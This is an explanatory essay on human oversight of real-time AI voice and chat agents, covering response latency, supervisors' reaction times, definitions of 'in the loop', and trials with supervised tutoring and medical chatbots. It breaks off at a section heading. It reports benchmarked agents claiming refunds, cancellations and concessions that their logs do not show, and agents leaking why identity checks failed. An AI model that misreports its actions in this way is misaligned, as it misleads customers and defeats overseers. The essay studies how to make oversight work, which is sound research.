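# Can Humans Oversee AI That Talks in Real Time?

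## What does it mean to oversee an AI during a conversation?

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation with a person and may also act for them, such as by booking an appointment, paying a refund or transferring the call. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test of eleven voice agents, reports that banks use them to route requests about payment cards and clinics use them for intake and reminders. *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration* (Knight, 2026), a trade-press report, describes AI as widespread in customer service generally, though few firms have connected it to enough of their systems to resolve a customer's problem from start to finish. Related systems tutor pupils, take medical histories and counsel people, some by voice and some in live text chat. These systems aim for conversational speed, which means replying quickly enough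 to feel like an ordinary conversation. In voice that is well under a second, and in text it is a few seconds.

A supervisor's job is to notice and correct the AI's errors, while the user is the person who talks to it. With many other AI products, the user is also the supervisor. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to chat products that tell users to check the answers, and to software agents that, as they work, ask users to approve actions. A telephone caller can do little checking or approving, because the caller hears a voice but can't see the records behind it.

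Suppose a customer calls his bank about a $35 late fee. The voice agent tells him that the bank will refund it within five days. But the agent never sent a refund request to the bank's payment system, and nobody else will, so the money won't arrive. The supervisor has six scrolling call transcripts on her screen and is reading a different one when the agent makes this promise, and the customer thanks the agent and hangs up.

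### What the AI says and what it does

Errors like this turn up in tests. Meyer and colleagues built a fictional bank with a working database, ran 3,300 simulated calls to their eleven voice agents, and compared what each agent said with the log of what it did. They found at least 27 plain mismatches across ten of the eleven agents. In 14 of them the agent announced something that the log did not support at all, and in four it contradicted a result the database had just returned. One agent told the caller that it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, but the log showed only one order and no cancellation. Twenty-seven in 3,300 is under one per cent, but it is a minimum, since the team counted only the failures whose written explanations named the mismatch. The rate at a real bank could be quite different because the callers were synthetic, an AI model did the grading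 with no human-marked answers to check it against, and the team works for the company that runs the test platform.

*Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which talk starts to have consequences. Before that point, the system can still revise its interpretation of what the caller wants. After it, the interpretation has gone into a stored record, a plan or a request that is ready to run. The survey also distinguishes steps that are easy to confuse. Choosing a tool is different from using it, using it does not prove that the bank's records changed, and a changed record does not prove that the caller got what he asked for.

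A supervisor has more time to review an AI's actions than its words. Twenty seconds of silence before a spoken sentence ruins a telephone call, but delaying a refund by twenty seconds does almost no harm, and the agent can keep talking in the meantime. A rule called a hold uses this difference. It stops the AI from taking a given action, such as a refund, a booking or a prescription request, until a person approves it, while the conversation continues. Hall (2026), in *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents*, a guide from the software company LiveKit, recommends a similar split between proposing an action and carrying it out, and claims that reviewers who receive a full summary of the case decide in 10 to 30 seconds.

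A hold would not have helped the customer with the late fee, though, because the agent never requested a refund. Some errors consist only of words, and they can do harm even if no action follows. The agents that Meyer and colleagues tested were good at refusing callers who tried to get past the identity check without passing it, but much worse at withholding the reason a check had failed. When callers tried to find out which detail was wrong, the agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly. An impostor who learns that the address was right and the telephone number was wrong has gained useful information, which a later correction cannot take back.

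### Five moments, and the phrase "in the loop"

People can act on an AI's conversation before deployment, before a message goes out, while the AI speaks, soon after a message, and after the conversation ends. Most writing on the subject uses the looser terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call these terms "vexingly ambiguous" and propose to distinguish them by what happens if the person does nothing. She is in the loop if no output appears until she acts, and on the loop if the output goes ahead unless she steps in.

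The test separates arrangements that look almost identical. One AI acts only if a person approves, while another acts unless a person vetoes the action within a short time. These are adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation, but when the supervisor steps away, the first AI can't act and the second goes ahead with everything.

Baum and Laux then divide the on-the-loop role by timing. Oversight is synchronous when the person can step in before the output takes effect, asynchronous when she reviews the output later and changes how the system behaves in future, and anticipatory when she sets limits beforehand and revises them as she sees how they work. Their example of anticipatory oversight is emergency braking in a self-driving car. The braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust the trigger's sensitivity beforehand.

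| When a person acts | What she can do about the refund sentence | Category in Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Forbid the agent to promise a refund until the payment system confirms one | On the loop, anticipatory |
| Before the message goes out (approval before sending) | Read the sentence and accept or edit it before the customer receives it | In the loop |
| While the AI speaks (live supervision) | Interrupt, or replace the AI in the call (takeover) | On the loop, synchronous |
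| Soon after the message (review after sending) | Spot the false promise and correct it while the customer is still on the line | Depends on what counts as the output |
| After the conversation (review after the conversation) | Ring the customer back; change the agent's instructions | On the loop, asynchronous |

How to classify review after sending depends on where one draws the boundaries of the decision, as Baum and Laux accept. If the output is the sentence, the supervisor is too late once the customer has heard it. But if the output is what the customer ends up believing about his $35, she can still correct it until he hangs up. An automated monitor, a separate program that checks the conversation as it happens, can help in either case by alerting her or pausing the AI.

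Other writers define these terms differently. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) also reserves "in the loop" for review before release, but its person "on the loop" watches alert counts and error trends over time, which is asynchronous work in Baum and Laux's scheme. The European Commission's expert group defined "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. By Baum and Laux's test, that capability alone only puts a person "on the loop". Hall uses "human in the loop" both for approving a refund and for handing the caller over to a human colleague. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

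Some of the confusion about "human in the loop" is historical. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and machine learning, where human answers become training data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept the metaphor for systems that are still learning from human feedback, but argue that it obscures what people do in current decision systems. In their reading, "on the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to, and it doesn't specify what she can see or whether her intervention would have any effect. A bank that advertises a human in the loop tells its customers very little unless it also says when that person can act, and on what.

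### What would make the oversight meaningful

Putting a person at one of these moments is easy, but it doesn't guarantee oversight. A supervisor who must click "approve" on every message, and does so without reading, is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense but isn't overseeing the AI. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view. Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for the on-the-loop role. That seems a little strict, since someone who carefully reads each message before releasing it is overseeing by ordinary standards. They allow one person to hold both roles at once, so the restriction matters little.

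*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It argues that a person oversees effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, and note that an override available for only a split second may be no use either. The supervisor at the bank has little power over the refund sentence itself, which takes a few seconds to say. She has much more power over what happens next, because she can join the call, ring the customer afterwards, or pay him the $35 so that the sentence becomes true.

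Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see the risk and to know what would reduce it. To check a promised refund, an overseer needs the payment log as well as the right transcript, because a false promise looks exactly like a true one in the transcript.

The third condition, self-control, means that she must be able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so dull a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. They treat that as a failure of oversight even though nobody has broken a rule. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concludes that the work has to be stimulating and leave the supervisor some autonomy. Six scrolling transcripts pose a different problem, because she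 can give her full attention to one and still miss the others.

Last, she has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else the system affects. Ordinary office arrangements can weaken that motivation. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who must file a report each time she overrides the system may let a doubtful output pass. A bonus for keeping calls short could plausibly have the same effect.

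Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the supervisor at the bank is more effective against some risks than others. She could not have stopped the false sentence, but she could have dealt with the missing refund if her screen had flagged it while the customer was still talking. This difference also matters for blame, because on their account the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Overseers seem to feel something similar. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one.

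### Control without a person at each moment

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begin with the system and the people around it. Their question came from the debate over autonomous weapons. Some critics held that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others replied that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures beforehand can keep enough control even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the reply in principle, since a person can have control in the moral sense without being close to the event in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough in practice, because a commander can follow them and still misjudge what the weapon can do.

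They set two necessary conditions instead of requiring a person at each moment. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would have changed had those been different. They explain it with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. Its answers were mostly right, but it would have labelled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her answerable for it.

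The voice agent fails the tracking test on the late-fee call. The bank wants customers to hear about refunds only when refunds exist, and the agent promised one when none did. A single call does not settle whether the system as a whole is under control, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require responsiveness to such reasons on a sufficient number of occasions, with the threshold depending on context. But their account does point to a remedy other than closer supervision. If the agent could mention a refund only after the payment system had confirmed one, its statements about refunds would be accurate whether or not a supervisor was watching.

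Tracing can fail even when everybody is competent and well-meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon and feels answerable for its use. The same could happen if a software vendor's engineers know that the agent sometimes announces refunds it has not made, but the bank manager who answers for the service has never heard of the problem. Adding a supervisor with six transcripts would not solve this unless somebody told her what to look for.

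Neither account requires an overseer to follow every call. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters and reversing its faulty decisions as forms of oversight, and both can be done outside the call. The accounts differ in how they treat the individual customer. A bank might satisfy both tracking and tracing with an agent that very rarely makes a false promise and a manager who understands and answers for that risk. The man with the late fee would still be $35 short, and he would depend on someone with the power and the information to notice his call.

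## Is there time to stop a spoken error before it is heard?

The supervisor would have to stop the false promise about the late fee after the agent has composed the sentence and before the customer hears it. That interval is short because people expect quick answers on the phone, and developers build voice agents to give them.

Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average answer began 208 milliseconds after the question ended, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were quickest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469. A later comparison of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

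### How people answer so quickly

People take longer than a fifth of a second to compose a reply. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews experiments in which people take about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture. They spend about 175 milliseconds choosing the concept, 75 finding the word, and the rest assembling its sounds. Describing a simple scene in a whole sentence takes about a second and a half.

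People can reply after short gaps because they start planning their reply while the other person is still talking. *Timing in Conversation* gives the example of a café customer who knows from the words "What can" that the barista is ready for the order. Levinson and Torreira describe an experiment that detected this planning in recordings of brain activity. Participants answered quiz questions in which the decisive clue came either early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") or at the end. In both cases, signs of speech planning appeared within half a second of the clue.

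A supervisor can use the same trick and prepare to stop the agent if she foresees what it is about to say. A call about a late fee, for example, makes a refund promise fairly likely. But preparation only shortens her reaction. People take about 200 milliseconds at their fastest to respond even to a signal they expect, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. If she waits with her finger on a button for the word "refund", she will press it after the customer has heard the word too. By listening she can cut off the rest of a sentence, but to prevent a word she needs to know about it before the agent says it.

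### Where a voice agent's time goes

Most voice agents are "cascades", in which one program transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply, and another program turns it into sound. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) describes the delays in order.

The system first has to detect that the caller has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed silence, usually about 500 milliseconds. A shorter wait risks interrupting someone who has paused to remember an order number. Newer detectors also use intonation and wording, so they can often detect the end of speech sooner. But when they wrongly predict more speech, the caller waits in silence until a backup timer runs out.

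Transcription runs alongside this detection. The language model then starts its reply, and the speech program can start turning the first words into sound while the model writes the rest. Twilio, which sells telephone services for such agents, suggests targets of 350 milliseconds for transcription, 375 for the model's first words and 100 for the first sound. Networks and buffers bring the total to about 1.1 seconds.

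Some research systems are faster. *Voice-Light* (2026) reports a median of 758 milliseconds over 36 replies, partly because the agent drafts replies before the speaker has finished, much as people do. The median was 667 milliseconds when it could use such a draft, and 1,513 milliseconds for the four replies in which it could not.

Callers may wait much longer than these figures suggest. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines of a haggling truck operator to three agents, in 77 calls each, and timed the replies at the listener's end (*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*). The median waits were 2.4, 2.6 and 3.1 seconds, even without a telephone network. Calling an outside tool, such as a price check, added about a second. In 31 per cent of one cascade's replies, the detector misjudged whether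 the operator had finished speaking and waited the maximum 2.5 seconds.

GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, was the quickest of the three, though not by a clear margin. It takes in sound and produces sound without separate stages, and it is "full-duplex", meaning it can listen while it talks. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that this let OpenAI remove the separate end-of-turn detector. OpenAI publishes a delay of 0.8 seconds. Popoca Moran and colleagues found almost exactly that delay in the model's own timestamps, but passing the sound through OpenAI's service added nearly 1.4 seconds that the timestamps don't include.

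Other measurements vary just as widely. *TASTE2* (2026) measured waits of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ChatGPT Voice's mobile app in March 2026, while the research model in *DuplexSLA* (2026) answered after about 0.3 seconds. These waits will probably shrink. In tests of four full-duplex models, *Decode Before You Hear* (2026) cut the computing time before a reply from 417–1,089 milliseconds to 74–241 milliseconds by doing much of the work before the caller's audio arrived.

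Many current agents take two or three seconds to reply, which is slower than conversational speed. The supervisor can use little of that time for checking, because nearly all of it passes before there is any reply to check. In a cascade, only speech synthesis and the trip to the caller's ear come after the first words of text. Those steps take roughly a fifth of a second in Twilio's budget and about half a second in *Voice-Light*.

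Speed can also create the kind of error she is looking for. In 65 per cent of the cases where GPT-Live had to wait for a tool to approve a price or a concession in the freight calls, it started talking before the answer arrived. It offered at least one concession that the tool had not recorded in 61 of its 77 calls, compared with 16 and 20 calls for the two cascades. Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test these counts statistically, but the difference is large. An agent that announces a refund before requesting one makes a very similar mistake.

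### How fast a supervisor can react

The supervisor has to take in the agent's words, understand them, judge whether they are true and then act. Simultaneous interpreters do the first two under similar pressure, since they translate a speech while it continues. *Ear Voice Span in English into Korean Simultaneous Interpretation* (Lee, 2002) analysed some 800 sentences and found that interpreters ran three seconds behind the speaker on average. *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text* (Yang, Li and Lei, 2025) lists several later studies with similar averages.

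Three seconds is probably longer than it takes just to follow speech. Interpreters must also find words in another language, and people who repeat a speech in the same language lag less, as Collard and Defrancq point out in *Predictors of Ear-Voice Span, a corpus-based study with special reference to sex*. Part of the lag is also deliberate, because interpreters usually wait for the main verb before they commit to a translation. A supervisor who reads "your late fee" likewise has to wait to learn what the agent will say about it.

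But a supervisor, unlike an interpreter, also has to check whether the speaker is telling the truth, which may mean looking away to the payment log. Interpreters become less accurate once they lag more than about four seconds behind the speaker, and Lee found that a long lag harmed their accuracy on the following sentence as well as the current one. A supervisor who spends five seconds confirming one statement could therefore easily miss the next.

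Research on automated driving covers the last step, acting. Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle and then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report an average of 2.72 seconds from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Cases from four car manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, the mean was 3.98 seconds, but one driver took 16.3.

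The car alerted these drivers to a problem, whereas the supervisor has to notice the false refund herself. But if she is already watching the right call, she has an advantage over the drivers, who may be looking at a film when the request comes. The driving figures are a reasonable guide to how long a person takes to respond to an alert, but they don't include the time needed to detect an error without one.

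The same research shows that stopping a machine is quicker than taking over from it. Drivers in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* took an average of 3.12 seconds to press a takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. Muting the agent is like pressing the button, but taking over the call also requires the supervisor to work out what the customer wants and what the agent has already said, which could take much longer than steadying a car.

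A warning can also come too late to use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars alerted their drivers to take over about half a second before leaving the lane. The drivers had the means and the authority to steer, but an average driver would have needed more than two additional seconds to take over.

### Reading ahead of the voice

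The supervisor's best chance is to read the reply before the agent says it. Suppose the whole text appears on her screen when the voice starts, and the agent speaks at 150 words a minute, an assumed round figure for unhurried speech. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Suppose also that she needs two seconds to decide that a word is wrong and stop the voice, which is optimistic compared with the driving studies.

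Each word then takes the agent 0.40 seconds to say and her 0.25 seconds to read, so she gains about 0.15 seconds a word (0.148 before rounding). She needs a two-second lead to stop a word in time, and gaining that lead takes 13.5 words. The 14th word is therefore the first she can keep the customer from hearing in full. The agent finishes that word 5.6 seconds into its reply.

Suppose the agent says, "We will refund your thirty-five dollar late fee within five days." The supervisor reaches "refund", the third word, after about 0.8 seconds. Even if she sees at once that the promise is false, the voice stops at about 2.8 seconds. By then the customer has heard "We will refund your thirty-five dollar" and most of the word "late". If she reads the whole sentence before judging it, the agent finishes speaking before she can stop it.

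The result changes if the agent opens with "I understand, and I'm sorry about the trouble this has caused you today." That adds 13 words, so "refund" becomes the 16th, and she can cut the agent off just as it starts to say the word. Whether a person can prevent a false statement may therefore depend on how many polite words the agent says first.

The 14-word figure is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

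| Assumption changed | First word she can stop | Seconds into the agent's speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14th | 5.6 |
| She needs three seconds to decide and act | 21st | 8.4 |
| She reads at 175 words a minute | 35th | 14.0 |
| The agent speaks at 180 words a minute | 25th | 8.3 |
| The text appears half a second before the voice starts | 11th | 4.4 |

Most of the unchanged assumptions favour her. She is giving one conversation her full attention, the payment log is already in view, and she checks for errors as fast as other people read. If she had six calls on her screen, she would usually be reading a different one when the error occurred.

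The calculation also assumes that the voice stops the instant she presses the button. In the freight calls, the agents kept talking for a median of 0.3 to 1.2 seconds after the recorded truck operator interrupted them. A mute button could be quicker because the system would not have to recognise an interruption first, but sound already on its way to the customer might still play.

The assumption that the text comes before the sound may not hold for full-duplex models. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live works on continuous streams of sound, and that OpenAI's server infers separate messages from partial transcripts and timing. The wording of the newest message, and even the speaker it is attributed to, can change as more speech arrives. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which offers the model for telephone agents, says that the model supplies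 the text of its responses. But if that text reaches the supervisor at the same time as the sound, reading at 238 words a minute doesn't help her, because she can't read words that have not yet appeared.

### Putting the voice on a delay

Live broadcasters have long handled a similar problem by transmitting programmes several seconds late, so that if a guest swears, a producer can cut those seconds before the audience hears them. In the example above, a two-second delay would let the supervisor stop even the first word.

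Broadcast delay works because the audience doesn't reply. In a radio phone-in, the host and the caller talk to each other without the delay, and only the listeners at home hear the programme late. The bank's customer is one of the two people talking, so he would notice the delay before every reply.

People read meaning into silence in conversation. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers. In one of their examples, a telephone caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers "Probably not" himself. Callers may be more patient with a machine. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite research in which delays beyond four seconds worsened people's experience of AI agents. With two seconds added, an agent as quick as *Voice-Light* would stay below that limit, at about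 2.8 seconds, but the three freight agents would take between 4.4 and 5.1 seconds.

With a delay, the agent may also have finished asking a question while the customer is still hearing the sentence before it. If the customer then says "OK", the agent can take that as the answer. A similar mistake happened in one of the freight calls even without an added delay. The agent had only begun to raise its offer when the operator said "OK" over it, and it registered a deal at 16,500 pesos. The log contained the full offer, a question asking whether the two sides agreed, and then "OK", so a supervisor reading it would think the operator had accepted terms that he had never heard.

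A less disruptive approach is to delay only risky sentences. The agent can say "let me check that for you", which needs no approval, while a person reviews a sentence about a refund. Short phrases like this make a wait feel shorter, according to research cited by Popoca Moran and colleagues, but they become a nuisance if they fill every pause. One agent in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents that use tools, used such a phrase in 88 per cent of its replies and talked over the user in almost half of them. Selective delay also needs a program to recognise risky sentences before they are spoken, and it may miss some.

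### Which interventions there is time for

It is not practical for a person to approve every spoken reply at conversational speed. Even if a reviewer took only two seconds per reply, which is optimistic, the wait would at least triple for an agent that answers within a second. Live text chat allows a few seconds for each reply, so approval before sending is more plausible there, and researchers have tried it.

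Live supervision can't reliably stop short false statements, such as "your refund is on its way" or "yes, you can take those together", but it has a better chance with long ones. If the agent spends a minute explaining a repayment plan, it says about 150 words, and a supervisor who was reading the text of that call could stop a mistake in most of those words before it was heard. Some of the harm from long instructions also comes from following them to the end, so a late interruption can still help.

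Actions are easier to hold during a call than speech. Voice agents in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* took about 4 to 10 seconds to complete a task with their tools, so callers already wait for these steps. But while a refund is on hold, the agent must not tell the customer it has gone through.

There may also be time to correct the agent before the call ends, though often not much. After the false promise, the customer might thank the agent, wait two and a half seconds for its answer and hear a short goodbye. If the thanks and the goodbye each last 1.7 seconds, the average Levinson and Torreira give for a stretch of speech, the call would be over in about six seconds. Drivers needed seven seconds to take full control of a car after being asked, and the supervisor gets no such request. She could press a single button within six seconds, however. If that button kept the agent from ending the call,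 she could read the log and join in while the customer was still willing to stay on the line.

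## What happened when people checked every message?

In live text chat, a person may have a few seconds to read a reply before it goes out. Several organisations have had people check every message an AI wrote to real pupils or patients, though at different stages. Tutors for five British schools approved messages before pupils saw them, physicians in Boston watched each chat as it happened, and physicians in France rated messages that patients had already received. There are fewer examples for voice, but one American company put remote workers behind the voice ordering systems at drive-through restaurants.

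### Tutors who approved every draft

Hundreds of British schools use Eedi's maths exercises in class, and the company also lets pupils chat online with human tutors. In a randomised trial in May and June 2025, LearnLM, an AI model Google had trained for teaching, drafted some of the tutors' messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and 165 pupils aged 13 to 15.

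Whenever a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 pupils, this was a prewritten hint. For the other 74, a tutor opened a chat, and the platform chose at random whether the tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM. In a supervised chat, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor had to approve, edit or replace it before it went to the pupil. Tutors had to revise a draft until they would be satisfied to send it as their own.

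LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts. The tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4 per cent) unchanged. Many of the other 926 needed only a small edit, such as deleting an emoji, and the median edit changed 59 characters.

Most of the edits dealt with pace, clarity or tone rather than mathematical mistakes. The largest group, 44.3 per cent, adjusted the pace of the conversation. LearnLM had instructions to lead pupils to the answer by asking questions, and it often kept asking after a pupil had understood. In one chat the pupil had already picked the right option, but LearnLM drafted a message asking why it was right. The tutor deleted the question and explained the step instead. Another 33.6 per cent of edits made a message clearer or fitted it better to the exercise, and 19.5 per cent changed its tone. Some of these edits drew on information LearnLM had no access to, such as the fact that the tutor had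 already helped the same pupil twice.

A later audit found no harmful content and five factual errors. One draft credited a pupil with saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to 3. Another misreported a pupil's choice as "Certain", and the tutor corrected it to "Impossible". A third contained the Chinese characters for "triangle".

The LearnLM Team reports these five errors as 0.1 per cent of all drafts, but the review that found them covered only the edits and rewrites. A wrong statement that a tutor approved without noticing would be among the 2,691 unchanged drafts, which the review left out. So tutors caught five errors, and the number they missed is unknown. The high approval rate doesn't show that they missed few, since tutors would approve most drafts if the drafts were good, but also if the tutors had begun to defer to the AI.

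The tutors were qualified teachers who understood the mathematics, and they could see the question and the pupil's answer on the chat screen. That was enough to check almost everything, whereas the supervisor at the bank needs the payment log.

After tutor-supervised chats with LearnLM, pupils corrected their mistake on the next attempt 93.0 per cent of the time, compared with 91.2 per cent after a chat with a tutor alone and 65.4 per cent after a hint. They also got the first question of the next topic right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent after a chat with a tutor alone, although the plausible difference ranges from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. No group of pupils chatted with LearnLM unsupervised, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' 926 changes contributed to these results.

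### How long the approval took

The trial could not measure the tutors' workload, because they switched between supervising and writing within the same hour. Afterwards, the LearnLM Team ran a small, informal simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played pupils. Those playing pupils started a new chat every minute until the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or they saw more than a minute of inactivity.

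Tutors working alone reached an average of 2.3 simultaneous chats, and tutors supervising LearnLM reached 3.5. But supervised chats also lasted longer, at 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9. At those rates, a supervising tutor completes about 41 chats an hour, and a tutor working alone completes about 35. The number of simultaneous chats rose by about half, but the number of pupils helped per hour rose by only 16 per cent.

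Even that gain is uncertain. The simulation recorded how many chats a tutor had open at the breaking point, and the hourly figures are right only if a tutor could keep working at that level. Nobody tested whether tutors still caught errors with 3.5 chats open. The report is also inconsistent about whether the chat lengths came from the simulation or the trial.

The figures give a rough idea of how closely a tutor could read. A typical supervised session had about eight turns. If each turn contained one draft, a tutor with 3.5 chats would have had 28 drafts to approve in 5.1 minutes, or one every 11 seconds. One of LearnLM's longer published drafts has 24 words, which takes about six seconds to read at the average speed of 238 words a minute. That leaves around five seconds to read the pupil's last message, remember which pupil it was, judge the draft and make any edit. This is feasible for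 a one-line maths question from a system that is usually right, but it would be very tight if the tutor had to look up a record.

Eight turns in 5.1 minutes is about one exchange every 38 seconds, including the time the pupil spent thinking and typing. The average wait for a reply was therefore shorter than 38 seconds, but the team does not say by how much. A pupil working out a sum may not mind waiting half a minute.

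Costs followed the same pattern as time. Using an average British rate of £35.29 an hour for online tutors, the team estimated that a supervised session cost £0.861 and an unassisted one £0.997. LearnLM accounted for less than half a penny of the supervised cost, and the tutor's time for nearly all the rest, so cheaper AI would hardly reduce it. A larger reduction would require tutors to review messages faster or review fewer of them, and either could mean more missed errors.

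Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a study in which AI-drafted replies to patients introduced errors and unnecessary details. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing such a reply than writing one themselves. The study concerned ordinary correspondence, where nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. LearnLM had an easier task, since Eedi's platform supplied it with the question, the wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding.

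### Physicians who watched each consultation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE wrote to them directly while a physician watched. It asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their own clinician, who received the transcript.

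Seven physicians shared the supervision, with one assigned to each chat. The patient shared their screen on a video call, and the physician watched with camera and microphone off. The physician saw each message at about the same time as the patient, so the only way to stop a bad one from doing harm was to interrupt before the patient acted on it.

Her instructions were to stop the chat in any of four situations:

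- she had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- the patient showed significant emotional distress because of the AI;
- she saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation;
- the patient asked to end the session.

No supervisor stopped a chat, but three times in 100 chats a supervising physician spoke to the patient, either during the conversation or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for saying that a past operation was still to come. Under the study's criteria, these remarks don't count as safety stops, but two of the three concerned emergencies.

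After every chat, the supervisor also held a debrief on the same video call to answer questions and correct anything AMIE had got wrong. For an error like the operation date, this was nearly as good as preventing it, because the patient had no reason to act on the mistake before then and the supervisor was certain to have the patient's attention. The customer with the late fee, by contrast, hung up as soon as he believed the problem was solved.

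### What zero stops in 100 chats can show

Zero stops in 100 conversations is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 3 per cent of AMIE's conversations really called for a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be just under 5 per cent (0.97 to the power of 100). If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance would be 37 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, zero in 100 therefore rules out rates above about 3 per cent, but not lower ones. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 3 per cent of those would be about 44 patients.

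This calculation also assumes that supervisors recognised every conversation that needed stopping. If they recognised only half, a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent. The study can't show what share they would have recognised, because nobody knew in advance which conversations contained a serious error. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in some chats, preferably with actors in place of patients, and count how many of those chats the supervisors stopped.

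Physicians later read transcripts of chats they had not supervised and rated the great majority favourably. Their few unfavourable ratings concerned gaps in the history AMIE had taken, including family history in four cases and medication in one. A missing question is hard to notice live because nothing wrong appears on the screen.

There were other errors that no live supervisor could have caught. Brodeur and colleagues checked the patients' records eight weeks after their appointments and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases and missed it in the other ten. A supervisor watching those ten chats might have found every suggestion reasonable, and might have been right given the information available at the time.

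The conditions were also favourable. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Patients knew that a physician was watching, so they may have behaved more cooperatively than they would have otherwise. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge both points and call the supervision "resource intensive".

That seems to understate the staffing required. Each chat occupied one physician from start to finish, including the debrief, and a different clinician then saw the patient as planned. Supervisors also had to help some patients set up screen-sharing, and about 7 per cent of those enrolled couldn't finish because of problems with their devices. Five supervisors who gave interviews said they mostly observed. The arrangement makes sense for testing a new system on real patients, but it doesn't save physicians' time, because it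 uses two of them for each patient.

Live supervision did not slow the conversation. The delays that became a problem after the first 50 chats came from a shortage of computing capacity, and the team solved them by switching to a faster model.

### Physicians with fifteen minutes to respond

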